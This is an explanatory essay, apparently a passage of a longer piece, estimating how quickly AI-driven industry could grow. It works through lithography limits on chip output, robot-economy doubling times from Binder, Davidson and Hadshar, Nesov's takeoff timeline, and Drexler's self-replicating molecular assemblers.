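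Large transformers, which convert grid power to a voltage the site can use, are also scarce. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years. Much of that time is probably spent waiting for work on the transformer to begin, but the queue will stay long until production increases.

Connecting to the grid can take longer still, because the grid operator has to study whether the lines can carry the extra load and may then have to build new ones. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically asked for a connection about five years earlier. That figure includes the time developers spent building the plants, so it is only a rough guide to how long a data centre might wait.

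Patel does not expect power to hold AI back in the United States for long. Compared with lithography, the supply chain for electricity is simple, and a company that can't get one kind of equipment can often use another. Colossus is a good example of this. Many small generators cost more to run than one large power station, but a company that earns enough from each chip can afford the difference. Patel estimates that the United States will add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

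### What more intelligence could shorten

The table sorts the main delays by cause. Its last column is a rough judgement of what a superintelligence could achieve by advising today's workers, with the machines they already have.

| Delay | Time now | Main cause | With today's workers and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for a factory or power plant | Months to years | Permit | Almost none, if the authorities agree |
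| Building a chip factory | 19 to 26 months on average | Physical process | Perhaps a year |
| Raising the yield | About a year | Physical process | Perhaps a few months |
| Assembling an EUV machine | 22 weeks, falling to 15 or 16 | Physical process | Somewhat less |
| Waiting for an EUV machine | More than a year | Missing parts and queue | Little change for the industry as a whole |
| Fitting out a data centre in an existing building | 4 to 6 months at best | Physical process | Perhaps 2 to 3 months |
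| Turbines and large transformers | 2 to 3 years | Missing parts and queue | Little change, but substitutes exist |
| Connection to the grid | Often several years | Permit and missing parts | Less study time, but new lines still take long |

The one-year estimate for a chip factory assumes that the machines are ready when the building is. Construction in Japan already averages 19 months, and better planning could let more crews work at once and more of the building arrive in finished sections. A company might also avoid most of the construction by converting an existing building, as xAI did. TSMC is converting part of an older factory in Taiwan to its 3nm process, according to an analyst quoted by LaPedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*.

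Advice helps least when the bottleneck is something that takes scarce machines and skills to make. A superintelligence could tell Zeiss how to polish a mirror in half the time, and if the method worked on existing equipment, output could double within months. But a method that needed new polishing machines, or new vacuum chambers for measuring the mirrors, would have to wait until someone built them. Training workers would also take time, though they might learn much faster with an expert adviser in an earpiece than apprentices do now.

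ASML's recent history suggests that the first kind of gain is worth looking for. The company found room for more machines in its existing clean rooms, and it sells upgrades for machines that customers installed years ago. ASML (2026) told its investors that many of these upgrades are software, so customers get more wafers almost at once and lose little production. There is no reason to think that the people who found these improvements found all of them.

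### Do lithography machines cap computing power?

Patel argues that the shortage will move down the supply chain and that EUV machines will be the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. He estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin, the Nvidia chips due in late 2026, needs about 55,000 wafers made on a 3nm process, 6,000 on a 5nm process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the 3nm wafers need about 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

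An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, which gives nearly 600,000 passes a year. At that rate, it takes about three and a half machines to make a gigawatt's worth of chips each year. The world has 250 to 300 EUV machines, and Patel expects about 700 by the end of 2030. If all 700 were used only for AI chips, they could make 200 gigawatts' worth a year.

That is ten times what he expects the United States to add in 2026, so the ceiling is high. The slow growth in the number of machines is a more serious limit. Going from 275 machines to 700 in five years is an increase of about 20 per cent a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. The stock was able to grow faster than the number of machines because chips improved and because factories switched production from phones and personal computers to AI. Factories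 can make that switch only once, and Patel thinks they have little production left to switch.

His own figures imply more room for growth than this suggests. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, 275 machines could already supply nearly 80 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips. Older machines are slower, and a line that makes phone chips can't always switch quickly. But a developer willing to outbid the phone companies might still get several more years of fast growth from existing machines.

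Chipmaking machines also need factories to house them. Making 200 gigawatts of chips a year would take 11 million 3nm wafers, or the output of about 37 factories that each start 25,000 wafers a month. If construction falls behind, machines could sit unused until clean rooms are ready. Commenters on the forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* were already discussing a shortage of clean-room space at TSMC in 2026 and 2027.

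#### The evidence in 2026

ASML's orders support Patel's claim. By July, the company had sold nearly all the EUV machines it can make in 2027, including the extra ones it plans to build. The analyst LaPedus quoted expected TSMC to get 38 machines in 2027, although it wanted about 45. By October, ASML had concluded that even its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand, and customers were asking about machines for 2030.

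Money alone has not solved the problem. A gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, and the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion, so chip buyers could pay far more for machines. Patel argues that the suppliers do not believe in the demand because they have lived through many booms and busts. Each company in the chain plans for a little less than its customer asks for. This delay comes from people's decisions, so a convincing forecast or a guaranteed order could shorten it.

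ASML's past plans are a reason not to trust its new ones too much. It once aimed to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, but it shipped 44 that year. Weak demand may explain part of the shortfall.

But output is now rising faster than Patel assumed. He said that very aggressive expansion would bring it to a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. ASML plans to raise output by 30 per cent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 per cent in 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines a year two years earlier. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that both increases fit into the existing clean rooms, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

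Patel also left out improvements in the machines, for simplicity. ASML rates its present model at 230 wafers an hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260. Patel's 75 is much lower, presumably because real production is slower than the rated speed. Because newer models will make up more of its sales, ASML expects 30 per cent more machines in 2027 to add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity than this year's machines.

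The following figures assume 275 machines at the start of 2026, none of which is retired, and 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

| Assumption | Machines at the end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year, if all make AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 700 | 200 |
| ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there | 755 | 215 |
| Output keeps growing 30% a year after 2028 | 865 | 245 |
| The same, and the average machine is a third faster | 865 | 330 |

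Even in the last row, capacity grows by only about a third each year. If ASML raises its output quickly, total capacity still grows slowly, because each year's machines add to a large stock of older ones. So the cap on growth is fairly robust, at least until about 2030 and for chips that need EUV.

Chipmakers could also make some chips without EUV. Patel's interviewer suggested going back to 7nm factories, which can print their patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times. Nvidia's A100, a 7nm chip, is still about a third as fast as its newer B100 when both use the same number format. Patel replied that this comparison understates the gap, because AI models run on hundreds of chips and lose time whenever data moves between them. He says that on two recent models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform the older Hopper generation by about 20 times at the same response speed.

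But Patel adds that Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process. Most of that 20-fold gain therefore came from design and networking, and a superintelligence could try to repeat some of it on 7nm chips. Patel accepts that companies may reopen the older lines if computing power becomes valuable enough, despite the higher cost and power use.

The cap limits the number of wafers, but an AI developer cares about how much useful work its chips can do. This is the cap's main weakness as a claim about computing power. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* expects the growth of computing to slow sharply from about 2032. In the forum discussion, one commenter objected that new chips will keep getting faster, and the author replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer processes need more EUV passes per wafer. That is a good answer for arithmetic per wafer under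 present designs, but it leaves out better software, which needs no new wafers. In another reply, the author gives a 50 per cent chance that AI takes off by 2032, before the slowdown.

The cap would matter most to a superintelligence that had already used up the gains from software and chip design. It could then get more wafers from the installed machines, perhaps doubling their output if today's gap between rated and actual speed is avoidable. After that it would need more mirrors, light sources and trained workers, and the time needed to double those would limit how fast chip production could grow.

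## Robots that build factories and more robots

Chip production grows slowly partly because few people can make the mirrors and light sources. If robots could do that work, and other robots could make those robots, the workforce would grow along with the factories. Extra builders can put up more buildings at once, though they can't make concrete set faster. Production could therefore double much sooner even if each factory took as long to build as before. Researchers call this accelerating growth an industrial explosion.

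### Why output can compound

Suppose a factory and its thousand workers can make the equipment for one more such factory each year. Today the owner would have to hire the next thousand workers away from other firms. If each factory also makes a thousand robots a year that can do the work, the owner has two factories after a year, four after two years and 1,024 after ten.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that population growth also limits how fast whole economies can grow, whereas once machines do the work, extra spending can buy more of every input. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, writes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and invest most of the rest in replacing worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

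This kind of growth needs no new science once the AI and robots exist. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

A whole network of mines, power stations and factories is a more plausible self-copying system than a single robot. Machines in the network make parts for other machines, which make parts for others in turn, so no single robot has to copy itself. The speed of growth depends on how long the network takes to produce a second network of the same size.

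### The first doubling

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated this time in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect people to do the physical work at first, with AI systems instructing each worker through cameras and microphones. They estimate that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. The last doubling seems doubtful outside rich countries, because most of the world's workers already do manual jobs. The tenfold gain would also happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

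Robots then take over the building work. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly robots could double in number with today's physical technology and an unlimited supply of cheap AI to direct them.

The first compares the value of a factory's equipment and buildings with the value that the factory adds each year. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year can produce its own worth in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, the note gives $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing's value added that year at $2,684.5 billion. The capital figure must also be in trillions, because CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces official data, gives the construction industry alone $458 billion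 of capital. Both numbers are wrong by the same factor, so their ratio still comes to about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate a little. The simple ratio also leaves out wages, which make up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but robots would probably cost less than human workers and could work day and night. Very capable AI managers might also make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Together, these adjustments bring the estimate down to a year or less.

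The ratio also ignores compounding, which shortens the doubling time. New equipment can start producing before the two years are over, so capital that yields half its own value each year doubles in about 1.4 years. But counting the capital of mines, power stations and building firms would lengthen the doubling time, because manufacturers rely on them and their capital would have to double as well.

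The second method, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less than the first, is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour as the average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the factory already exists, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because cheap AI could replace the human planning and engineering that may account for half of a robot's cost.

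Both methods give about a year, but they share several assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar estimate around a year for the first doubling in their main text, but "a few years" at the end of their appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was strong.

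### Learning to build more cheaply

Manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of a product. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before the cost halves. Most industries need between one and ten doublings, and the American economy as a whole needs about three. Computer chips are an extreme case and need only a fifth of a doubling. Their only source for robots gives one doubling but does not publish its data, and they settle on a range of one to five.

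They also assume that robots that are twice as easy to make will multiply twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. That is impossible if every doubling takes at least some minimum time.

Energy would also limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10^14 humanoid robots as energy-efficient as the human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots takes about 30 doublings. At their middle rate of learning, the doubling time would have fallen from a year to a few hours by then. They consider days or weeks a more believable minimum, based on how fast small animals breed.

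This extrapolates a cost trend over a billionfold increase in production. A lower cost also does not always mean a shorter wait. If a robot factory costs half as much but still takes a year to build, the same money buys two factories, but neither is ready sooner. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that one kind of equipment with a poor learning rate could hold back all the others.

### Following the supply chain

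Binder's estimate includes the mines, power stations and construction firms that the first method leaves out. It relies on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His forecast was off by a couple of percentage points.

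The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the 398 that correspond to a listed product and adds two more, for robots and data centres. It assumes that AI can do all human work but that each industry keeps using its 2017 methods.

John von Neumann, the mathematician, worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. If *x* lists the yearly output of every industry, then

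*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

*Ax* is the goods the industries use up in production, such as steel and electricity. *Dx* is the replacements for worn-out equipment. *B* is the amount of equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so *gBx* is the new capital required to grow at rate *g*. Nothing is left over for consumers. The largest possible *g* is von Neumann's maximum growth rate, and the corresponding *x* is the mix of industries that achieves it.

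The equation is simple when there is only one industry. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output requires $2 of machines, uses up 30 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents' worth of machinery. That leaves 60 cents to spend on new machines. Output then grows by 0.6 divided by 2, or 30 per cent a year, and doubles in about 2.3 years.

Binder finds a doubling time of about a year for the real tables. The table below converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row adds an obstacle to those above it.

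| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time at wartime hours |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays before new capital starts work | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

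On wartime hours, factories run day and night except for maintenance and other necessary stops. The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Even if they averaged six months for equipment and two years for buildings, an economy on wartime hours would double in about a year and a half, counting the cost of robots and computing.

Most of the cost is in ordinary industrial equipment. At the maximum growth rate, robots account for only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent. In Binder's series, the doubling time at today's hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI workers need ten times as much computing. Growth would then be little more than half as fast, though still extremely fast by historical standards. This contradicts the claim in his essay that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and data centres would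 not change the growth rate significantly.

Other industrial countries give similar results. In a coarser version of the calculation, rich countries average 1.3 years, and Germany takes 1.8.

Minerals do not change these figures much, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Copper becomes harder to get as miners turn to poorer ores, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than to one, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants require more capital per unit of energy.

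### Why the first doubling is slower

Those rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no economy today does. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output but 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Before the economy can double every year, it has to build up the industries that make equipment for other industries.

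Binder modelled this transition with simplified tables of 71 sectors. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because these industries start small and other sectors can supply them. Electricity grows most slowly, because the industry is already large and adding capacity takes a lot of capital. Its first doubling takes about four years and its second about two more. Running all equipment at wartime hours could shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four.

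The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. During this time investors compete with everyone else for machinery and builders, so physical goods become more expensive at first. Factories might even employ more people than before.

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of one year and Binder's estimate of four years therefore measure different things. The first is roughly the time self-copying capital needs to reproduce itself. The second is longer because it starts with an economy built for consumers, in which much of the capital is houses, shops and hospitals that are little use for making machine tools.

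### When new capital has to wait

Delays make little difference to Binder's doubling time because it is long compared with the time it takes to build a factory. A small illustrative model, not taken from any of these authors, shows how this changes when production becomes more efficient.

Suppose that capital yields *y* times its own value in new capital each year and that 5 per cent of it wears out. New capital starts work one year after the factories produce it. In an economy growing at the rate *g*, the capital entering service today comes from last year's smaller economy, which was *e*^(−*g*) times the present size. So

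*g* = *y* · *e*^(−*g*) − 0.05

If *y* is 1, capital produces its own value in a year. The equation gives a growth rate of about 0.54, and the economy doubles in about 16 months. If *y* is 10, the growth rate is about 1.73 and the doubling time is about 5 months. Raising productivity tenfold therefore makes growth only about three times faster.

| Yearly yield of capital | No delay | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 1 year |
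|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.2 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 27 days | 2.5 months |

Without a delay, raising productivity tenfold raises the growth rate roughly tenfold, as Davidson and Hadshar assume. With a delay of a year, doubling the yield from 1 to 2 raises the growth rate by only about half. Once the yield is 10, cutting the delay from a year to three months raises the growth rate slightly more than another tenfold rise in productivity would. A superintelligence running such an economy would benefit from looking for buildings that crews can put up quickly, even if they cost more.

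Binder reaches the same conclusion with a similar equation in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. When the delay is long compared with the doubling time, growth rises only with the logarithm of productivity. He assumes that AI removes all the time spent on permits and that round-the-clock crews match the fastest building times on record. The remaining delays include the time it takes for concrete to harden and for chip factories to raise their yield.

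He leaves out the years that customers now wait for turbines and transformers, because they spend most of that time in a queue. This is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but at the start of the build-out the queues would still cause delays.

### Cheaper and shorter-lived equipment

Binder's first estimate assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. Robots would reverse this. In the third part of his series, he therefore estimates how fast the economy could grow using only methods that exist or once existed, and he gets a doubling time of four to eight months.

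Part of the gain comes from no longer building offices and other facilities for human workers. Another part comes from using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and replacing it later. In an economy that doubles every year, total output grows more than a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. The machine therefore contributes a tiny share of the total for almost all of its life, and making it last that long isn't worth the extra cost.

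Older production methods also become attractive again in a robot economy. For seventy years American manufacturers have replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but required more capital per unit of output. As a result, the maximum growth rate that Binder calculates has fallen by more than half since 1947. A 1947 steel mill that needed fifty workers and few machines could suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and much more machinery.

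These gains are less certain than the one-year estimate. Nobody has tested how far factories could cut the durability of their equipment, and the tables are hard to use for comparing goods made in different decades. An engineer who commented on the third part proposed going further by making everything smaller. He reasoned that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, which would cut the doubling time to about five weeks, although the tiny factories would then have to build full-sized ones.

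#### Energy payback

Binder also looks for a limit that would apply to better technology. Every machine takes energy to make, including the equipment that supplies the energy. The energy payback time is how long a power source needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels can grow by at most a tenth each day, so doubling takes at least about a week. In general, the growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time.

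With present technology, this limit is quite strict. Binder estimates the payback time for a solar-powered electricity industry at about 1.6 years, so an economy that relied on it would need at least about 13 months to double. When he includes all other industries, the minimum rises to about 17 months.

Better panels could loosen the limit a lot, since most of a panel's weight is there to help it survive decades outdoors. Binder sketches a thin plastic sheet, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots would unroll on the ground and replace after a year. The system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. When he includes the energy and time needed to build the factories that make the sheets, the shortest doubling time for this design is about 16 days. His other designs have doubling times of 9 to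 23 days.

This is a limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and the rest of the economy could grow more slowly. The design depends on perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers do not yet use at scale in this kind of cell. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains whose minimum times are hard to work out from physics.

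### If AI has to wait for the robots

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. AI developers can run millions of copies of a new model almost at once, but it would take years to make the first million robots. In Vladimir Nesov's 2026 forecast, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, the slow build-out of robots and factories could hold back AI itself. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

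Nesov argues that the next AI systems may think 100 to 1,000 times faster than people but learn new skills slowly. They would gain deep skills only when developers trained the next model, which takes weeks or months. Making training much faster would require far more computing power, just as the slowdown he expects from about 2032 begins.

| Stage in Nesov's forecast | Years |
|---|---|
| AI systems automate the building of their successors | 2028 to 2032 |
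| They make robots useful for most work | 2030 to 2034 |
| Robot industry can support as large a computing build-out as human industry | 2034 to 2039 |
| It builds computing power a thousand times faster | 2044 to 2050 |

The last stage assumes that robot industry doubles every year, which would multiply it by 1,024 in ten years. The same growth would take about 13 years with the illustrative model's 16-month doubling time, and less than seven with a doubling time of eight months. Nesov also assumes that a thousand times as much computing makes each round of model-building a thousand times faster. This is true only if developers can spread a training run over that many more chips without losing efficiency.

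He means the timetable as an upper bound. A new way of learning could set off a rapid software explosion at any time, but if nobody finds one, he expects industrial growth to provide centuries' worth of research by 2050.

One reader told Nesov that he thought robot production would start several years earlier, because investors and governments would pay for factories before robots became profitable, as they have done for data centres. Nesov answered a similar objection by saying that data centres also existed before ChatGPT, but construction reached a trillion dollars a year only some years after ChatGPT had shown that AI could make money. Investors may act earlier next time because they have seen this happen once, but they would still need suppliers able to expand.

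Another reader doubted that nothing fundamentally new would be invented before the 2040s. Nesov replied that it took more than 60 years to invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The reader objected that earlier computers were too weak to run a useful transformer. This objection weakens Nesov's example but fits his broader argument that new algorithms often depend on having more computing power.

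### What could delay it

In the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) discussed the series with Binder. A forum user who reposted the episode commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because Binder assumes that AI can do all human work, and the remaining doubts are about how soon that will be true and whether people will allow it.

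Some tasks may resist automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, because they limit how much an economy gains from better machines for other tasks. They calculate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in private business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with better machines for the tasks already automated.

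Binder replies that people whom robots replace can move to the tasks that remain. If one task in twenty still needs a person, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. That is a little over four doublings, and by then AI might have learned the remaining tasks. The argument works well for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but less well for skills like polishing Zeiss's mirrors, which former drivers and accountants could not take up at once, even with an AI instructor.

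Chips could be such a bottleneck. Readers of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked whether the most advanced chips would limit growth everywhere else, given how slowly the number of lithography machines grows. Binder doubted it because chips are a small share of the capital that the economy needs, but an input can be a small share of spending and still be hard to expand. He had not studied the matter in detail, and he acknowledged that his tables could hide such a bottleneck inside a larger sector. He also acknowledged that growth could be much slower if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumed, though he expected the cost of running them to fall soon.

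Firms may also take years to adopt the new machines. A three-year delay would be large compared with the time between the arrival of human-level AI and the first doubling of industry, which Binder's model puts at about four years. It matters less for the date at which the explosion ends. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error there, since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

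Regulation could last longer. Binder argues that a ban in one place would move the factories to another, and that some country would eventually accept them for the wealth they bring. Self-copying industry can also start small, which supports his argument. In a simple version of his model, investing 13 per cent of national output each year doubles the economy in about five years, and investing only 0.1 per cent doubles it in about twelve. But a small country would still need to import advanced chips and machine tools, which a few large countries could refuse to sell.

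Another reader asked who would buy all the goods. Binder estimates that raising everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings. Further growth might depend on new wants, on governments competing for power, or on the machines' owners choosing to keep expanding. Binder calculates that output would double every 20 months if the owners reinvested only half of it.

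Today's robots are far from able to run this economy. They can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A commenter on Nesov's forecast, citing the Financial Times, wrote that about 85 per cent of humanoid robots are sold in China and that education and research account for three-quarters of demand there. Some buyers are government-backed training centres that sell their data back to the manufacturers. Few customers buy humanoids to replace workers yet.

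Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough. Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks. Machines have lacked the intelligence to work without a person controlling them or programming every movement. Even if AI supplied that intelligence, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. In 2025 Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 humanoids had ever been made, and reaching 25 million would take at least eight doublings. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and at that pace eight doublings would take nearly half a century. Binder's forecast of tens of millions within a few years therefore depends on existing industries, such as carmaking, switching quickly to making robots.

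## Molecular machines that copy themselves

A robot factory is a large building full of heavy machines, all of which have to be made. Much smaller machines might copy themselves far more quickly. If a machine smaller than a bacterium could copy itself out of simple chemicals, and the copies could then build other things, construction would take almost no time, apart from the time needed to build the first machine.

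In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines that copy themselves. In the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) writes that people have always handled atoms in bulk to make everything from flint tools to silicon chips. Molecular technology would instead put individual atoms and molecules where the designer wants them. Drexler called a machine that does this an assembler.

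### A copy every thousand seconds

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's description of an assembler at length. The assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions encoded as bumps on a molecular tape and moves the arm accordingly. Conveyors bring in small groups of atoms. The arm presses each group against the unfinished structure, and a chemical reaction bonds it there.

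Drexler's replicator would be fast because its parts are small. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times as often. Drexler assumed that the machine would place a million atoms a second, because a fast enzyme, a protein that speeds up reactions in cells, processes almost a million molecules a second. He estimated that a complete replicator with several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

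Each copy then makes copies too. The table assumes that every atom is carbon, so that one machine weighs about 2 × 10^−17 kilograms.

| Time since the first machine | Doublings | Number of machines | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 12.8 hours | 46 | 70 trillion | 1.4 grams |
| 15.6 hours | 56 | 72 thousand trillion | 1.4 kilograms |
| 18.3 hours | 66 | 74 million trillion | 1.5 tonnes |

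After ten hours there are barely enough machines to see, and about eight hours later they weigh more than a tonne. The result does not depend much on Drexler's safety margin. Lighter machines of 150 million atoms each would need 69 doublings to reach a tonne, but each doubling would take only 150 seconds, so the process would take about three hours. If the heavier machines had arms ten times slower than Drexler assumed, they would take about a week.

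Errors could matter much more. If a single misplaced atom ruined a copy, an error rate of one per billion atoms placed would leave 37 per cent of copies working, and reaching a tonne would take about 40 hours instead of 18. With one error per hundred million, only one copy in 22,000 would work, and reaching a tonne would take more than thirty years. A good design would tolerate some errors or correct them, but Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds is of little use without very high accuracy.

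### From a bottle to a factory

Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of specially prepared chemicals and stops copying itself when they run out. Making a tonne of replicators therefore takes at least a tonne of the right molecules, which an ordinary chemical plant would have to supply at first.

Drexler later decided that tiny self-copying machines were needlessly complex. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes desk-sized factories instead. They use what Freitas and Merkle call convergent assembly, in which the smallest machines join molecules into blocks, larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on. If every part consists of a thousand smaller parts, ten levels are enough to get from molecules to a car. All the levels work at the same time, and the largest arms make only a few movements. The factory in *Nanosystems* would make objects of about a kilogram in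 a cycle of about an hour.

By 2006, Drexler was writing that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products "in hours or less". If those products could be the parts of more factories, and their total mass doubled every five hours, one factory would become a million tonnes of factories in under six days.

Growth on that scale would also need a lot of energy, so Binder's energy payback limit applies here too. Drexler expects to make solar material for about a cent per square metre from feedstock that costs a dollar a kilogram, which implies that a square metre weighs about 10 grams, a tenth as much as Binder's plastic sheet. Suppose that making a kilogram takes 100 megajoules, about twice the energy in a kilogram of petrol, and that each square metre supplies 40 watts on average. The material would then take seven hours to supply the energy used to make it, and its area could double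 every five hours at best. With these illustrative inputs, Drexler's estimate of hours is not absurd even for a solar-powered industry, provided that the material is extremely thin and almost all the energy goes into making more of it.

### Designing ahead

Fast copying would make design the slow step again, unless the designs already existed. Drexler uses the term "designing ahead" for using known science to design things that only future tools can make. Because the design work would already be done, a computer that took 18 months to design and a day to build would appear a day after the first suitable factory, as would every other product designed in advance.

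Nobody can yet measure the parts, so *Nanosystems* leaves wide margins, as chip designers do for a new manufacturing process. It describes computers made of sliding diamond rods. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the rods would be a poor choice for performance but were easier to analyse in 1992 than molecular electronics. Drexler's rough sketch of a jointed arm allowed for millions of atoms, but a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596.

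However, Freitas and Merkle reported that by 2004 nobody had produced a complete design for an assembler, and that a coordinated team would need some years to do so. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* works out how to combine many tiny fabricators into one factory, including their power and cooling. It could not fully establish whether this would be feasible, because nobody had complete specifications for the fabricator itself. Years of design work are the kind of delay that a superintelligence could remove.

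### What living things prove

Living things already copy themselves, and their speed is the best evidence that build time could fall so far. Drexler's replicator would take about as long to copy itself as a bacterium does in good conditions, well under an hour. Algae populations can double in less than a day on sunlight. In Forethought's examples, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Small things generally grow faster, partly because they have more surface per gram and so can absorb material more quickly.

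These differences become very large when growth continues. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time for a billionfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds (Drexler's replicator) | 8 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 hours |
| 1 day | 1 month |
| 6 weeks (rats) | 3½ years |
| 1 year (about Binder's robot economy) | 30 years |

Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, so physics allows complicated machinery to replicate that fast. Such machinery can also follow instructions. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read a genetic message and join amino acids into whatever protein it specifies. But a bacterium may be too simple to start a whole industry, since the copies must eventually build machines that build everything else. Forethought therefore also considers flies and rats, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings.

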